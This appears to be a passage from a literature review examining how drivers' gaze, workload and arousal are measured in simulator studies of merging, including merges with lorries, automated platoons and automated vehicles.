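Nilsson, Victor and colleagues (2020) directly measured looks at another car in *On-to-off-path gaze shift cancellations lead to gaze concentration*. Men drove towards an intersection in a moving-base simulator while a car approached from the right. They did this with no added task, with a 1-back task and with a 2-back task. Usable gaze data came from 25 of the 36 participants.

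| | No task | 1-back | 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the road ahead | 49.7% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Share of time looking at the other car | 17.4% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| Approaches with no look at the other car | 0% | About 5% | More than 20% |

During the approach, which took about 12 seconds, drivers looked at the other car for about two seconds with no task and about one second with the 2-back task.

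Nilsson and colleagues could examine how this happened because the digits in the n-back task came every two seconds. Among drivers looking at the road ahead when a digit began, 29% had looked elsewhere one second later in the 2-back task, against 56% in a comparable second without a task. Drivers already looking elsewhere returned to the road just as quickly with or without a task. Drivers doing the task generally did not make up later for the looks away from the road that they had missed. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that looking back at the road is automatic, while looking away from it needs deliberate control, which fits the cognitive control hypothesis.

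The timing of the load affects how widely drivers look. Halin and colleagues had 29 people drive in a simulator and occasionally add two numbers, such as 83 and 42. Averaged over whole drives, gaze was slightly less concentrated with the sums than without them, with a percent road centre of 73 instead of 76. But while people were working out a sum, their gaze was narrower, with a horizontal spread of about 7 degrees compared with about 8 degrees between sums. Halin and colleagues suggest that drivers looked around afterwards to catch up on the traffic. Nilsson and colleagues saw no such catching up, perhaps because the digits in their task left no long breaks. Averaging gaze over a merge and the road after it could therefore hide a narrowing of gaze, or even show the opposite.

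The demands of driving itself have less consistent effects. In Bakhchina and colleagues' study, drivers spread their fixations more widely in the city than on the highway. In *Oscillatory and gaze signatures of socio-emotional speech processing*, however, higher visual and spatial load in a driving task narrowed people's gaze but did not significantly change how often they blinked.

These findings suggest that a driver under heavy mental load might look less at a car alongside during a merge. This is uncertain, because the n-back digits and the sums had nothing to do with traffic. A driver who is thinking hard about what the other car will do has a good reason to keep looking at it. In Nilsson and colleagues' experiment, the driver also had right of way and the other car stopped.

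### What looking time at the other car can mean

The best argument for using looking time is that drivers have to check an unpredictable object more often. Suppose a driver looks away from the other car and assumes it will hold its speed. If the car accelerates or brakes at *a* metres per second squared, the driver's estimate of its position will be off by ½*at*² metres after *t* seconds. A driver who can tolerate an error of 2 metres can look away for 2 seconds if *a* is at most 1, but for only 1 second if *a* could be 4. If each look lasts half a second, the share of time spent looking at the car rises from 20% to 33%. An AV that changes speed unexpectedly could therefore increase visual demand, which would be measurable as an increase in looking time.

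But people also look longer at things when they have capacity to spare. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulated highway for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation. With automation on, average ratings of mental demand fell from 19.3 to 10.3 on a 21-point scale, while the total time drivers spent looking at roadside billboards rose from 3.2 to 6.3 seconds. They also recognised more of the billboards afterwards, so they were probably paying attention to them. Drivers can ignore a billboard more safely than a car in a merge, but someone who finds a merge easy may still watch an AV out of curiosity.

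Looking time also depends on the driver's decision. In *Now or never*, Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people videos from a car on a merging lane. Participants pressed a button to indicate whether their car should merge in front of another car visible in the side mirror. Zgonnikov and colleagues divided the time spent looking at the mirror by the time taken to decide.

When the lane was about to end, people who looked at the mirror for a larger share of the time were more likely to reject the gap. For example, among decisions that took about 1.4 seconds in one of the most time-pressured conditions, people accepted about 70% of gaps when they looked at the mirror for less than 57% of the time, and about 25% when they looked at it for more than 75% of the time. Rejections also took 0.7 seconds longer on average, which left more time to look. So if drivers yield to AVs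 more often than to human drivers, their looking times could differ even when the workload is the same.

A longer encounter also increases the total time a driver spends looking at the other car. A driver who looks at it 30% of the time will accumulate 2.4 seconds in an eight-second merge and 3.6 seconds in a twelve-second one. Researchers should report the share as well as the total, although the share can also mislead. If the driver resolves the conflict early and then watches the empty road, the share falls even though resolving the conflict took just as much looking.

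Gaze direction is also an imperfect measure of attention. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, point out that drivers can miss things they look at and can notice things they aren't looking at directly. For example, a driver glancing over their shoulder may look at the guardrail while checking for cars in peripheral vision. An eye tracker would then record no looking time on a car that the driver had seen.

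If drivers look longer at an AV than at a human-driven car in otherwise similar merges, researchers can reasonably conclude that the AV received more visual attention. To conclude that it also raised workload, they need further evidence, such as higher ratings of mental demand or slower responses in a detection task. They also need to compare merges of similar length in which the driver made the same decision about who goes first.

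## Simulator experiments on merging into programmed traffic

In most merging experiments, researchers program the other vehicles' speeds and gaps in advance, so every participant meets the same traffic. If drivers report more workload among lorries than among cars, the likely cause is the lorries rather than another participant's driving.

Elderly drivers process information more slowly and usually compensate by taking more time, which is hard at a merge. De Waard, Dijksterhuis and Brookhuis (2009), in *Merging into heavy motorway traffic by young and elderly drivers*, therefore tested whether extra lorries on the motorway would cause more trouble for elderly drivers than for young ones. They studied driving behaviour and mental workload while varying the type of traffic, the density of lorries, the length of the acceleration lane, and whether there was a slow car ahead. Some drivers also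 had a system that encouraged them to speed up if they were going too slowly.

The extra lorries were no worse for elderly drivers than for young ones, except that elderly drivers merged at a lower speed. The longer lane and the support system made merging easier, while the slow car made it harder.

Driving slowly helps in some situations, such as turning left, because it gives the driver more time. But Dijksterhuis, Veldstra and colleagues (2012), in *Silver People*, point out that a merging driver who matches the speed of the traffic can accept a smaller gap. A driver who joins 100 km/h traffic at 70 km/h and then accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared takes 5.6 seconds to match its speed. In that time the car behind gets 23 metres closer, so the gap has to be that much longer to be safe. Slowing down on the ramp gives the driver more time to think but makes the final merge harder.

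### Lorries, roadworks and tunnels

*The consequences of an increase in heavy goods vehicles* (De Waard, Kruizinga and Brookhuis, 2008) reports an earlier experiment in which people joined a simulated motorway with no lorries, with the usual mix of lorries and cars, or with 70% more lorries, which formed a column in the slow lane. Drivers rated joining beside the column as more effortful and riskier. Their heart rate clearly showed when they joined the traffic, but it was less clear whether it differed between the types of traffic.

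The ratings therefore differed between conditions, while heart rate differed between merging and ordinary driving. Effort and risk ratings rose together, so fear may account for part of the higher effort ratings. Fear or turning to look over the shoulder could also have affected heart rate.

In the same experiment, fog had little effect, perhaps because drivers slowed down in it and so kept the demands on them about the same. Drivers missed their exit most often when there was a column of lorries, but the lorries were hiding the exit signs, so the missed exits are not clear evidence of overload.

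Merges at roadworks are different because a lane ends and its drivers have to move over. *Drivers' merging behavior data in highway work zones* (Shakouri, Ikuma and colleagues, 2016) provides data from 30 students who each drove through twelve simulated work zones. The zones combined two layouts, three placements of the warning signs, and light or heavy traffic. One lane closes in the conventional layout, while in a "joint merge" both lanes narrow into one and neither has priority.

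The students filled in the NASA-TLX after every drive, producing 360 questionnaires. Each student experienced every combination of conditions, so researchers can compare conditions within the same people. The simulator recorded driving separately in five parts of each work zone, but each rating covered the whole drive. The ratings can therefore show that one layout was harder overall, but not whether the hard part was the merge or the approach to it. In related simulator work, drivers rated mental demand, time pressure and overall workload higher in the conventional layout than on a road with no roadworks.

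A single workload rating for a long drive can fail to reflect a short merge at all. In *Safety Concerns Regarding Merging in Tunnels*, Ceci, Young and colleagues studied drivers already on the main road. Twenty-three people drove through a tunnel and along a freeway at 80 and 100 km/h, passing two on-ramps on each 7 km stretch. Four vehicles came down each ramp, and one merged between the participant and the car ahead.

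Drivers strayed out of their lane 46 times at the first ramp of a stretch and 25 times at the second, compared with 5 times on similar stretches without a ramp. But workload ratings averaged between 6.8 and 8.2 out of 20 and did not differ significantly between the tunnel and the freeway or between the two speeds. These results are compatible because each rating covered at least 7 km, and the two merges made up just over 1 km of that.

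The programmed traffic may also have caused some of the lane excursions. To stop participants from speeding up or changing lanes, Ceci and colleagues programmed one car ahead and one alongside to match the participant's speed. Participants who would normally have moved over for the merging car couldn't, and may have swerved instead. Lane excursions therefore show that the merge disrupted driving, but they are not a good measure of how much thinking it took.

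### Systems that help with merging

Sánchez-Mateo, Pérez-Moreno and Jiménez (2020), in *Driver Monitoring for a Driver-Centered Design and Assessment*, wanted to use a phone app to reduce the mental load of merging by advising the driver to speed up, slow down or go. Of the 99 drivers they surveyed, about 70–80% said they rarely or only sometimes felt stressed when merging. But 50–60% reported medium or high stress when they reached the end of the lane too slowly, couldn't see well, or found a truck or bus in the lane they wanted to join. The stress from trucks and buses fits the ratings of the lorry column, although stress is not the same as workload.

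The app receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars by radio and calculates when each will reach the end of the merging lane. It aims for a margin of at least two seconds. For example, if the merging car is 200 metres from the end at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and a motorway car will also get there in 10 seconds, the merging driver has to cover the 200 metres in 8 seconds to arrive two seconds earlier. At a constant speed they would cover only 160 metres in that time, so they need to accelerate at (200 − 160) / (0.5 × 8²), or 1.25 metres per second squared. This is below the app's limit of 2, and the car would reach 108 km/h. If the speed limit allows this, the app advises the driver to go in front. Otherwise it looks for a gap further back.

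This saves the driver from estimating the arrival times by eye, but the driver now has to read the display and decide whether to follow it. The app could therefore add load as well as remove it. Sánchez-Mateo and colleagues compared several displays in a simulator, with mental load as one of the criteria, and then tested a prototype in a real car.

The app's calculation assumes that the motorway car will hold its current speed, although the app keeps updating the figures. In the survey, more than 80% of drivers said they make room for merging vehicles when conditions allow. A driver who slows down on the app's advice may therefore find the other car slowing down too, and the two drivers still have to decide who goes first.

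In a master's thesis from Delft, *Evaluating two automation feedback aids' influence*, De Jonge (2019) automated the whole merge. In a truck simulator, the truck merged into a gap of 1.5 or 2.1 seconds, and participants could abort the manoeuvre. The analysis covered 36 people and 432 merges, half with each gap. Participants aborted 36 merges into the shorter gap and 5 into the longer one, but their skin conductance did not differ between the two gaps.

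De Jonge called the two gaps the "high workload" and "medium workload" conditions. But a gap is part of task demand, and a shorter one doesn't give a person who isn't driving much more work to do. Participants may have aborted because the merge looked dangerous. The shorter gap may also have raised their workload without this showing in de Jonge's measure, the slowly changing level of skin conductance, which is poorly suited to a brief event.

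### Merging into an automated platoon

Cooperative adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and a set distance from the car ahead, using sensors and radio messages from nearby vehicles. Cars with this system can safely follow each other more closely than human drivers can, but a platoon of them may be hard to join. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2016) examined this in a moving-base simulator with 60 drivers, 48 of whom provided usable data.

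Participants drove for 30 to 35 minutes in a dedicated lane where traffic moved at about 113 km/h. They left by an exit ramp and rejoined from an on-ramp four times. All participants steered manually. One group also controlled their own speed throughout. A second group had automatic speed control in the lane but not on the ramps or during merges. For the third group, the system controlled speed throughout and lined the car up with the middle of a gap, so the driver only had to steer into it.

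| | Manual speed control | Automated except during merges | Automated throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Gaps in the traffic | 0.7 to 1.5 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Mean NASA-TLX | 45.9 | 24.5 | 17.4 |
| Collisions in the first merge | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Collisions in the other three merges | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average distance used to merge | 550 m | 527 m | 489 m |

At 113 km/h, a gap of 1.1 seconds is 34 metres long. A car 6 metres long that merges into the middle of it has about 14 metres to spare at each end. The two groups that controlled their own speed collided with another vehicle in 24 of 132 merges, or 18%. The third group had no collisions, but this does not show that the system would be safe on a road, because the simulation made a collision impossible unless the driver overrode the system or lost control.

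Participants gave their NASA-TLX ratings aloud after the first merge, while cruising between the third and fourth merges, and after the fourth merge. Each time, they rated the preceding minute or so. The group with manual speed control reported significantly more workload than each of the other groups at all three points. The two groups with automation differed significantly from each other only after the first merge.

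### Whether the ratings measured the merges

The Federal Highway Administration's researchers concluded that controlling speed raises perceived workload. The cruising ratings support this, because only one of the three groups was controlling its speed while cruising. The ratings after merges are harder to explain. Drivers with manual control reported more workload than drivers with automation except during merges, but controlling speed during the merge can't explain the difference, because both groups had to do it.

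The traffic may account for part of the difference. Drivers with manual control faced gaps of varying lengths, while the others faced uniform gaps, although the average gap was 1.1 seconds in both cases. Participants who had controlled their speed for most of the drive may also have let that affect their ratings of the merge, even though the question was only about the last minute.

Collisions make the workload ratings after the first merge harder to interpret. Nine of the 17 drivers with manual control had just collided, as had 5 of the 16 who had automation except during merges and none of the 15 with full automation. The workload ratings followed the same order. A collision can raise the frustration rating and make people judge their performance as poor, regardless of the mental work involved. But collisions can't fully explain the ratings, because the group with manual control still gave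 the highest ones after the fourth merge, when only one of its members had collided.

Averaged over all three groups, the ratings were 37.6 after the first merge, 25.2 while cruising and 25.0 after the fourth merge. On average, then, drivers rated the fourth merge as no more work than driving straight ahead. Over the drive as a whole, however, skin conductance was significantly higher in the merge periods than in the cruising periods before them, so the questionnaire apparently did not detect a difference that skin conductance did.

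Practice is one possible reason. Drivers who controlled their own speed had 14 collisions in the first merge and only 3 or 4 in each later one, so they were clearly learning. Joining the platoon may have become easy by the fourth merge. But drivers were also getting used to the simulator and the questionnaire, which could have lowered any rating given later in the drive. Participants rated their workload while cruising in the practice drive, but the study doesn't report those ratings, so readers can't use its published figures to separate the effect of merging from the effect of time.

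The rating after the fourth merge may also have included some easy driving, since a minute is longer than most merges. And the average includes the drivers with full automation, who had little to do at any point. The fourth merge may therefore have been harder than cruising for someone merging by hand, but this isn't good evidence that it was much harder.

### Why skin conductance did not separate the groups

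Skin conductance did not differ significantly between the three groups, although their ratings differed greatly. The Federal Highway Administration's researchers suggest that the task was too routine to raise arousal or that their equipment was not sensitive enough. Neither explanation fits very well with the clear rise in skin conductance during merges, although the equipment could still have missed smaller differences between groups.

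A simpler explanation for the lack of a group difference is that the researchers standardised each driver's skin conductance against that driver's own average, which largely removes differences in average level between groups. The result is therefore weak evidence that automation left arousal unchanged. The same applies to pupil size and eyelid opening, which they also standardised.

Standardised scores can still show whether the groups changed differently over the drive. If merging by hand is more arousing than merging with automatic speed control, skin conductance should rise more between cruising and merging in the groups without speed control. The interaction between group and period was not significant (χ² = 17.26, 14 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.24).

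This result is more informative than the comparison of averages, but the test was not very sensitive. It covered any difference in pattern across eight periods, whereas a single comparison of the average rise from cruising to merging would have been more likely to detect a consistent effect. Standardising also shrinks large rises more than small ones, and each group had only about 15 people with usable data. A reanalysis could use each driver's unstandardised rise from cruising to merging, which would remove differences in resting level but keep differences in the size of the response.

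It is also unclear how much of the merge the skin conductance data covered. Each period lasted 15 seconds. According to the study's table of periods, the first three merge periods began 45 seconds before the driver completed the merge, so they ended 30 seconds before it. The fourth ended 40 seconds before. Drivers with manual control used an average of 550 metres to merge, measured from a point on the ramp just after an intersection with traffic lights. Anyone who averaged more than 66 km/h over that distance would not have reached that point by the end of the merge period.

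If the table is right, much of the "merge" data comes from the intersection and the beginning of the ramp, before most drivers had to fit into a gap. The text describes the periods as the last part of the merge, so the table may be wrong. Either way, it's unclear whether the work of merging caused the rise in skin conductance. Turning the wheel could have contributed, because the electrodes were on the fingers of the left hand.

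Drivers with manual control looked at the merging area more often than drivers with full automation, averaging 2.65 fixations against 2.34, but they also took longer to merge. When the researchers divided looking time by the length of the merge, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the extra looks may simply reflect the longer merge.

### What scripted traffic can and cannot show

Scripted traffic is well suited to questions about the road and traffic density because researchers can change the number of lorries, the gaps or the length of the ramp and keep everything else the same. The findings on lorry columns and longer acceleration lanes depend on this control.

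Even so, participants partly determine the conditions in which they merge. In the Federal Highway Administration's experiment, drivers with manual control could choose among gaps of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds. They showed no significant preference and seem to have taken whichever gap was next to them at the bottom of the ramp. The average gap they entered was 1.14 seconds, almost the same as the average available. If participants in another experiment waited for long gaps, those who found merging hard might end up with easier merges than everyone else. To measure how gap size affects workload, researchers need to control which gap each driver gets and collect a rating for each gap.

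Scripted traffic can't show how much mental work it takes to negotiate with another driver. On a real ramp, a driver may speed up slightly to see whether the other car will make room, and then react to what it does. If the other car is programmed to hold its speed whatever happens, a driver who has realised this no longer needs to guess what it will do and only has to fit into the gap.

Several participants who collided had expected the car behind to make room. One said, "In my mind, I think he should have let me in." The Federal Highway Administration's researchers think the car's unexpected failure to do so may have caused more of the collisions than any lack of driving skill. They also suggest that drivers improved partly because they learned that the other cars would not respond as a human driver might. The first merge therefore surprised drivers in a way that ordinary traffic usually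 would not, and in later merges they had to do much less guessing about the other cars than they would in ordinary traffic.

It is hard to predict whether scripted traffic makes merging more or less work than real traffic does. If most real drivers make room, as those surveyed by Sánchez-Mateo and colleagues said they do, then scripted traffic that never yields is harder to join. But a human driver who hesitates can also create work that a steady stream of cars does not. *Other road users' adaptations to increase safety* (De Haan, Stuiver and colleagues, 2022) examined how other people respond to the behaviour of older drivers. If others slow down for an older driver who merges slowly, an experiment with scripted cars will make the merge seem harder for that driver than it is on the road.

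Programming the cars to react to the participant doesn't necessarily solve this. The cars in Ceci and colleagues' tunnel reacted by matching participants' speed, but this only kept participants from speeding up or changing lanes. Under a more realistic rule, the other car would yield or not depending on what the participant did. Participants would then no longer all meet the same traffic, and researchers would lose some of the control that a script gives them.

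A script is most realistic when the real vehicles would also ignore the merging driver. The Federal Highway Administration's researchers assumed that, when drivers merged without assistance, the platoon would not open a gap in advance and would adjust its spacing only after the new car had moved in. For such a platoon, the high ratings and frequent collisions in the first merge may be a reasonable warning of what new users would experience. They are much weaker evidence about merging next to an automated car that slows down when it detects someone on the ramp.

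## Simulator experiments in which drivers meet an automated vehicle

When an AV adjusts its speed to the driver beside it, the two respond to each other during the merge, as two human drivers would. To test whether merging with such an AV takes more work than merging with a person, researchers need a baseline in which people merge with each other on the same road and from the same starting positions. A computer model of a driver is a poor substitute because, as Scarì and colleagues point out, the simple models common in this field misrepresent how people drive. A difference between the AV and the model could therefore be due to the model's errors.

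Recordings of real traffic rarely show the same two drivers meeting more than once, so researchers can't tell whether a long standoff was typical of that pair or a one-off. This is one reason why Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *Interactive Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, argue for experiments in which the same two people drive against each other repeatedly.

### How a coupled simulator makes merges comparable

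In Siebinga and colleagues' set-up, each run begins in a tunnel, where both participants can see the two cars but can't control them. They get control of the pedals once both cars have left the tunnel, and the lanes join about 50 metres later. The cars average 10 metres per second, so the drivers have about five seconds to reach that point. The experimenters ask them to hold their initial speed but avoid a crash, and the steering wheel vibrates when they deviate from that speed.

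The conflict resolution time runs from when the drivers get control until the cars would no longer collide if both held their current speeds. Suppose both cars are 30 metres from the merge point, one travelling at 10 metres per second and the other, whose driver has braked, at 8. The faster car will reach the merge point in 3 seconds, when the slower one will still be 6 metres away. If the cars are 5 metres long, they will just miss each other, so the conflict counts as resolved.

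Siebinga and colleagues also calculate how severe the conflict is at each moment. Either car can go first, so for each order they work out how much the difference in speed between the cars would have to change to avoid a collision. They scale the result from −1 (the widest safety margin) to 1 (the most severe conflict). In their example merge, it was easier from the start for the right-hand car to go first, and it did.

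This signal tracks task demand through the merge, so researchers could compare it second by second with a fast workload measure such as pupil size. It can also show that drivers still have work to do after the conflict resolution time ends. In the example, the cars were on a collision course again after the lanes had joined because the car behind was catching up.

Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how behaviour in this simplified set-up relates to natural merging. Scarì and colleagues' experiment is closer to ordinary driving. Participants sat inside a virtual car, could steer, and sometimes met an AV.

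### Merging with an unannounced automated vehicle

Scarì and colleagues first propose a framework for evaluating interaction-aware controllers, based on research into how people interact with robots. The framework has four parts, and they chose one kind of measure for each. The table shows these measures and what changed when the other car was an AV.

| Part of the framework | What it covers | Measure in the experiment | Result with the AV |
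|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction effect | Trust, comfort and sense of safety | Perceived safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel | Drivers felt safe less often and unsafe more often |
| Interaction perception | Whether drivers find the AV's behaviour clear and socially appropriate | Questionnaire after the drives | 13 of 20 drivers noticed differences between cars of different colours |
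| Interaction effort | Workload, situation awareness and smoothness of movement | Total time spent looking at the other car | Longer in both lanes |
| Interaction ability | How well the AV performs and adapts to people | Collisions, and how often the merging car went first | No significant difference in collisions |

Twenty people, mostly students and researchers at Delft University of Technology, took part in ten pairs. They wore headsets with built-in eye trackers, and noise-cancelling headphones to keep them from talking to each other. Cruise control held their speed until the merging lane began, when both drivers took over the pedals at the same moment. The speed limit was 80 km/h.

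After ten practice merges with each other, participants each did 40 merges in random order, 20 on the motorway and 20 on the ramp. In each position, ten merges were with the other participant and ten with an AV. The experimenters had told participants that they would meet only each other.

The AV used an interaction-aware controller that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published in 2018. The controller picks the manoeuvre with the best predicted result. The original tests involved eight people in a simulator with a view from above, and the analysis mostly covered average trajectories and whether people yielded. Scarì and colleagues had to adapt the controller to their simulator, so they replaced its model of how the car moves, changed its limits on acceleration and steering, and retuned the weights used to score results.

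Fourteen merges ended in a collision. Scarì and colleagues report collision rates of 1% with another person and 3% with the AV, a difference that was not significant. The difference may be even smaller, because they count 200 trials in each of the four conditions, but two participants who merge with each other share one merge. If each shared merge is counted once, the ten pairs did 200 merges with each other, with 3 collisions (1.5%), and had 400 encounters with an AV, with 11 collisions (2.75%).

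On the ramp, who went first depended significantly on whether the other car was automated (p = 0.024), although Scarì and colleagues describe the difference as slight. There was no significant difference on the motorway.

Scarì and colleagues based their main comparison of perceived safety on drivers' answers at the moment the merging car crossed the lane marking. The curves for the whole merge showed the same trend, but the researchers did not test those statistically.

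In the questionnaire, one participant described the AVs' "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour", and another called the AVs "aggressive, reckless". The questions mentioned the cars' colours, which may have prompted people to look for differences. But the complaints are specific enough that many participants probably noticed something during the drives.

### Whether longer looks meant more work

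Scarì and colleagues conclude that the AV increased drivers' workload, which they measure by the duration of fixations. *An Evaluation of the Merging Interaction between Humans and Interaction-Aware Vehicles* (Scarí, 2024), the master's thesis on the experiment, uses the same measure. Scarì and colleagues support the measure by citing a puzzle-game study by Liu and colleagues. In that study, however, total fixation time hardly changed with load, and the analysis did not cover looks at any one object.

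The participants' comments make higher workload plausible. One said the green car, an AV, "didn't know what he wanted to do". A driver facing a car that seems undecided has to keep checking it and revising their guess about what it will do next. But looking time could also have increased for several other reasons.

The simplest explanation is that merges with the AV may have lasted longer. Scarì and colleagues added up the time drivers spent looking at the other car, from the moment they got control until the centre of the merging car crossed the lane marking. They don't report how long this period lasted in each condition, or what share of it drivers spent looking at the other car. When the participant was on the motorway and the AV on the ramp, the AV's lane change ended the measurement. At 80 km/h, if the AV changed lanes 50 metres later than a human driver, the participant would have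 2.25 more seconds to look at it.

The cars' relative positions also matter because of how the software identified a look. It summed the head and eye angles to get the direction of gaze, and counted a look whenever the gaze reached or passed the direction of the other car, or turned more than 50 degrees from straight ahead. Scarì and colleagues included the 50-degree rule because drivers sometimes checked on a car beside or behind them by looking only roughly towards it.

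A car 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side is only about 8 degrees from straight ahead, and a glance at the roadside beyond it also counts as a look at the car. If the car is level with the driver or further back, the gaze has to turn by 50 degrees to count. So if the AV was ahead of participants more often than the human driver was, measured looking time would have been longer for the AV even if participants moved their eyes in the same way. The difference in who went first from the ramp suggests that relative positions differed there. Relative position can't easily explain the result for drivers on the motorway, where the order did not differ significantly.

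Drivers may also have been more cautious with the AV. Of the 13 participants who noticed differences, seven said they responded conservatively, for example by keeping a larger distance or waiting for the other car to act. Five said they took the initiative, such as by speeding up to get in front. A driver who has decided to let the AV go first may watch it closely until it has passed, but has little left to decide. Zgonnikov and colleagues' mirror experiment likewise linked more looking to rejected gaps.

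The virtual cars had no mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to check behind them. Scarì and colleagues call this the study's main limitation, and add that tiredness from wearing the headset may have reduced head movements in later trials. Random ordering should have spread this tiredness fairly evenly across the conditions. The missing mirrors are a bigger problem if the AV spent more time behind participants than the human drivers did, because each check on the AV would have taken longer. Either way, the looking times in seconds probably don't apply to cars with mirrors.

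Familiarity is another possible explanation. All ten practice merges were with the other participant, so by the end each driver had merged 30 times with the same person and 20 times with AVs. Two people who keep meeting can learn each other's habits, or settle into a routine such as always letting the car on the motorway go first. An AV might have attracted more looks than a familiar partner, but no more than a stranger would have. The AVs were also green or grey, while the participants' cars were yellow and blue. This difference could have attracted a few extra looks, though probably not many after 20 encounters.

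A second measure of workload, such as ratings or a detection task, could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Scarì and colleagues used neither. The drop in perceived safety is not a substitute, because a driver can feel unsafe without having much to think about.

The experiment still gives good evidence that people reacted differently to this AV without knowing what it was. By the study's own rule, they looked towards it for longer in total. They also felt less safe, and most noticed that some cars behaved differently. Collision counts alone would not have shown any of this, which supports Scarì and colleagues' case for asking drivers about their experience. The results apply to one retuned controller. One participant reported that the AVs "would slow down, skid and crash", which might reflect the retuning more than the idea of predicting how people will respond.

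### Brain activity at an intersection

Measuring brain activity doesn't necessarily show more clearly whether a driver is working harder. In *Safe, efficient and socially-compatible decision of automated vehicles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), 24 people drove a simulated truck across an intersection without traffic lights while an AV approached from the side. Each person met three versions of the AV at three speed limits. Two electrodes on the scalp recorded EEG, and after each crossing the drivers answered eight questions, such as how safe, relaxed or confused they had felt.

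One of the three versions of the AV followed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules about safe distances and right of way. The other two used game theory, a method for choosing an action when the result also depends on what someone else does. Both weighed safety against speed, but only one also accounted for the truck driver's interests and whether the driver could see the AV. This "socially compatible" version could brake early to stay out of the truck's blind zone.

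The socially compatible AV had 6 near misses close enough to trigger its emergency braking, compared with 11 for the rule-based AV and 15 for the simpler game-theory version. Drivers also rated it better than the simpler version on most questions, including how confusing its behaviour was.

This is a problem for using looking time to measure workload. An AV designed to stay in view may get more looks than one in a blind zone, yet confuse the driver less. Applied here, Scarì and colleagues' measure could make the AV that drivers found clearer appear to cause more workload.

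Li and colleagues used EEG to measure drivers' emotions. They cite earlier work in which alpha and theta activity rose with pleasure and beta activity rose with positive emotion. All three were higher with the socially compatible and rule-based AVs than with the simpler version, and they took this as a sign that drivers were more satisfied.

If researchers interpret these signals as measures of workload instead, the higher theta suggests that drivers worked harder with the two AVs they supposedly liked better, but the higher alpha suggests that they worked less hard. The EEG results therefore don't show which AV was easier to deal with.

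Li and colleagues checked the EEG against the questionnaire, and the two agreed in 44 of 61 sets of recordings (72%). This gives some support to the emotional interpretation of the EEG, but they don't report how often the two would have agreed by chance. The questionnaire ratings used were about comfort, satisfaction, relaxation and happiness, so they provide little information about workload. The experiment also had no crossings with another human driver, so it can show that one AV was better than another, but not whether any of them was harder to deal with than a human driver.

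### Skin conductance behind a braking car

In an experiment at Oregon State University, drivers seemed calmer around an AV, the opposite of what Scarì and colleagues found. Wang, Hurwitz and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Driving Simulator Experiment Data with a Multi-Agent Connected Automated Vehicles Simulation*, had people follow cars on a simulated highway. An AV braked hard in front of them at one point, and a human-driven car did at another. Among the 21 people with usable recordings, skin conductance peaks were 70% more frequent when the human-driven car braked than when the AV did.

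Wang and colleagues call this a difference in stress. It could also be a difference in workload, but hard braking is sudden and frightening, so arousal is the safer interpretation.

Even that is uncertain because of the timing. The researchers counted skin conductance peaks from the moment the car in front began to brake until it stopped. The cars were travelling at 55 miles per hour (about 25 metres per second), so if the car in front braked at 6 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in about four seconds. In Gruden and colleagues' takeover study, skin conductance took almost eight seconds on average to respond. Many responses to the braking may therefore have come too late to count, and some of the counted peaks may have reflected how tense drivers already were. In a four-second recording, a single extra peak also raises the rate by 15 peaks per minute.

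Drivers might have been tenser before the human-driven car braked because its speed varied at random by up to 5 miles per hour, while the AV held its speed and lane position perfectly. The AV also had "Self-Driving" written on the back. Participants may have been calmer behind it because they trusted automation, because a steady car is easier to follow, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the AV always had both the label and the steady driving.

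In the parts of the experiment without hard braking, participants left a time gap behind the AV that was about 9% shorter on average than the gap they left behind the human-driven car. Drivers under 34.5 years old left an 18% shorter gap, while older drivers left a 2% longer one. The researchers chose this age cut-off after seeing that nobody above it described themselves as "unconcerned" about following an AV, so the exact age shouldn't be taken too seriously.

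*Evaluation of the human interaction with automated vehicles on highways* (Chand, Jashami and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the same experiment, also reports whom drivers blamed for collisions. Two of the four people who hit the human-driven car blamed it, while all six who hit the AV blamed themselves. This is consistent with participants trusting the AV, but ten collisions are too few to establish that.

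### Believing that a car is automated

To isolate the effect of believing that a car is automated, researchers can make all the cars drive the same way and tell participants that some are automated. Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) did this with 17 people in a fixed-base simulator in *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*. Participants waited at a stop sign while traffic passed at 50 km/h. They could pull out into one small gap, forcing the next car to brake, or wait for all the traffic to pass. The experimenters told them that the automated cars were programmed defensively to avoid collisions. In one block of trials, participants could earn extra money by finishing within a time limit.

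| | Pulled out before a human-driven car | Pulled out before an AV |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 34.1% | 27.1% |
| Time limit | 69.4% | 89.0% |

Under time pressure, people were much more willing to pull out in front of an AV. The reported p-value of 0.002 is probably too small, because the test treated each participant's roughly ten decisions as independent, but the difference is large. Without time pressure, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so it could easily be due to chance.

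Drivers in the experiment by Trende and colleagues probably pulled out sooner because they believed the AV would brake. They might have behaved differently if they had known only that the car was automated. A driver who is sure the other car will brake also has less to judge, which could reduce workload. The experiment did not measure workload, but its result shows how labeling a car as automated could affect measures of it. Drivers who pull out sooner spend less time watching traffic, so their total looking time would probably fall whether or not the decision was easier.

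In *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022) used a similar cover story and added fNIRS, which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain. They analysed data from 12 people, who each turned left across traffic at 100 intersections. The AVs were yellow and had no visible driver. This time the gap people accepted half the time was almost the same, at 3.09 seconds before an AV and 3.08 seconds before a human-driven car.

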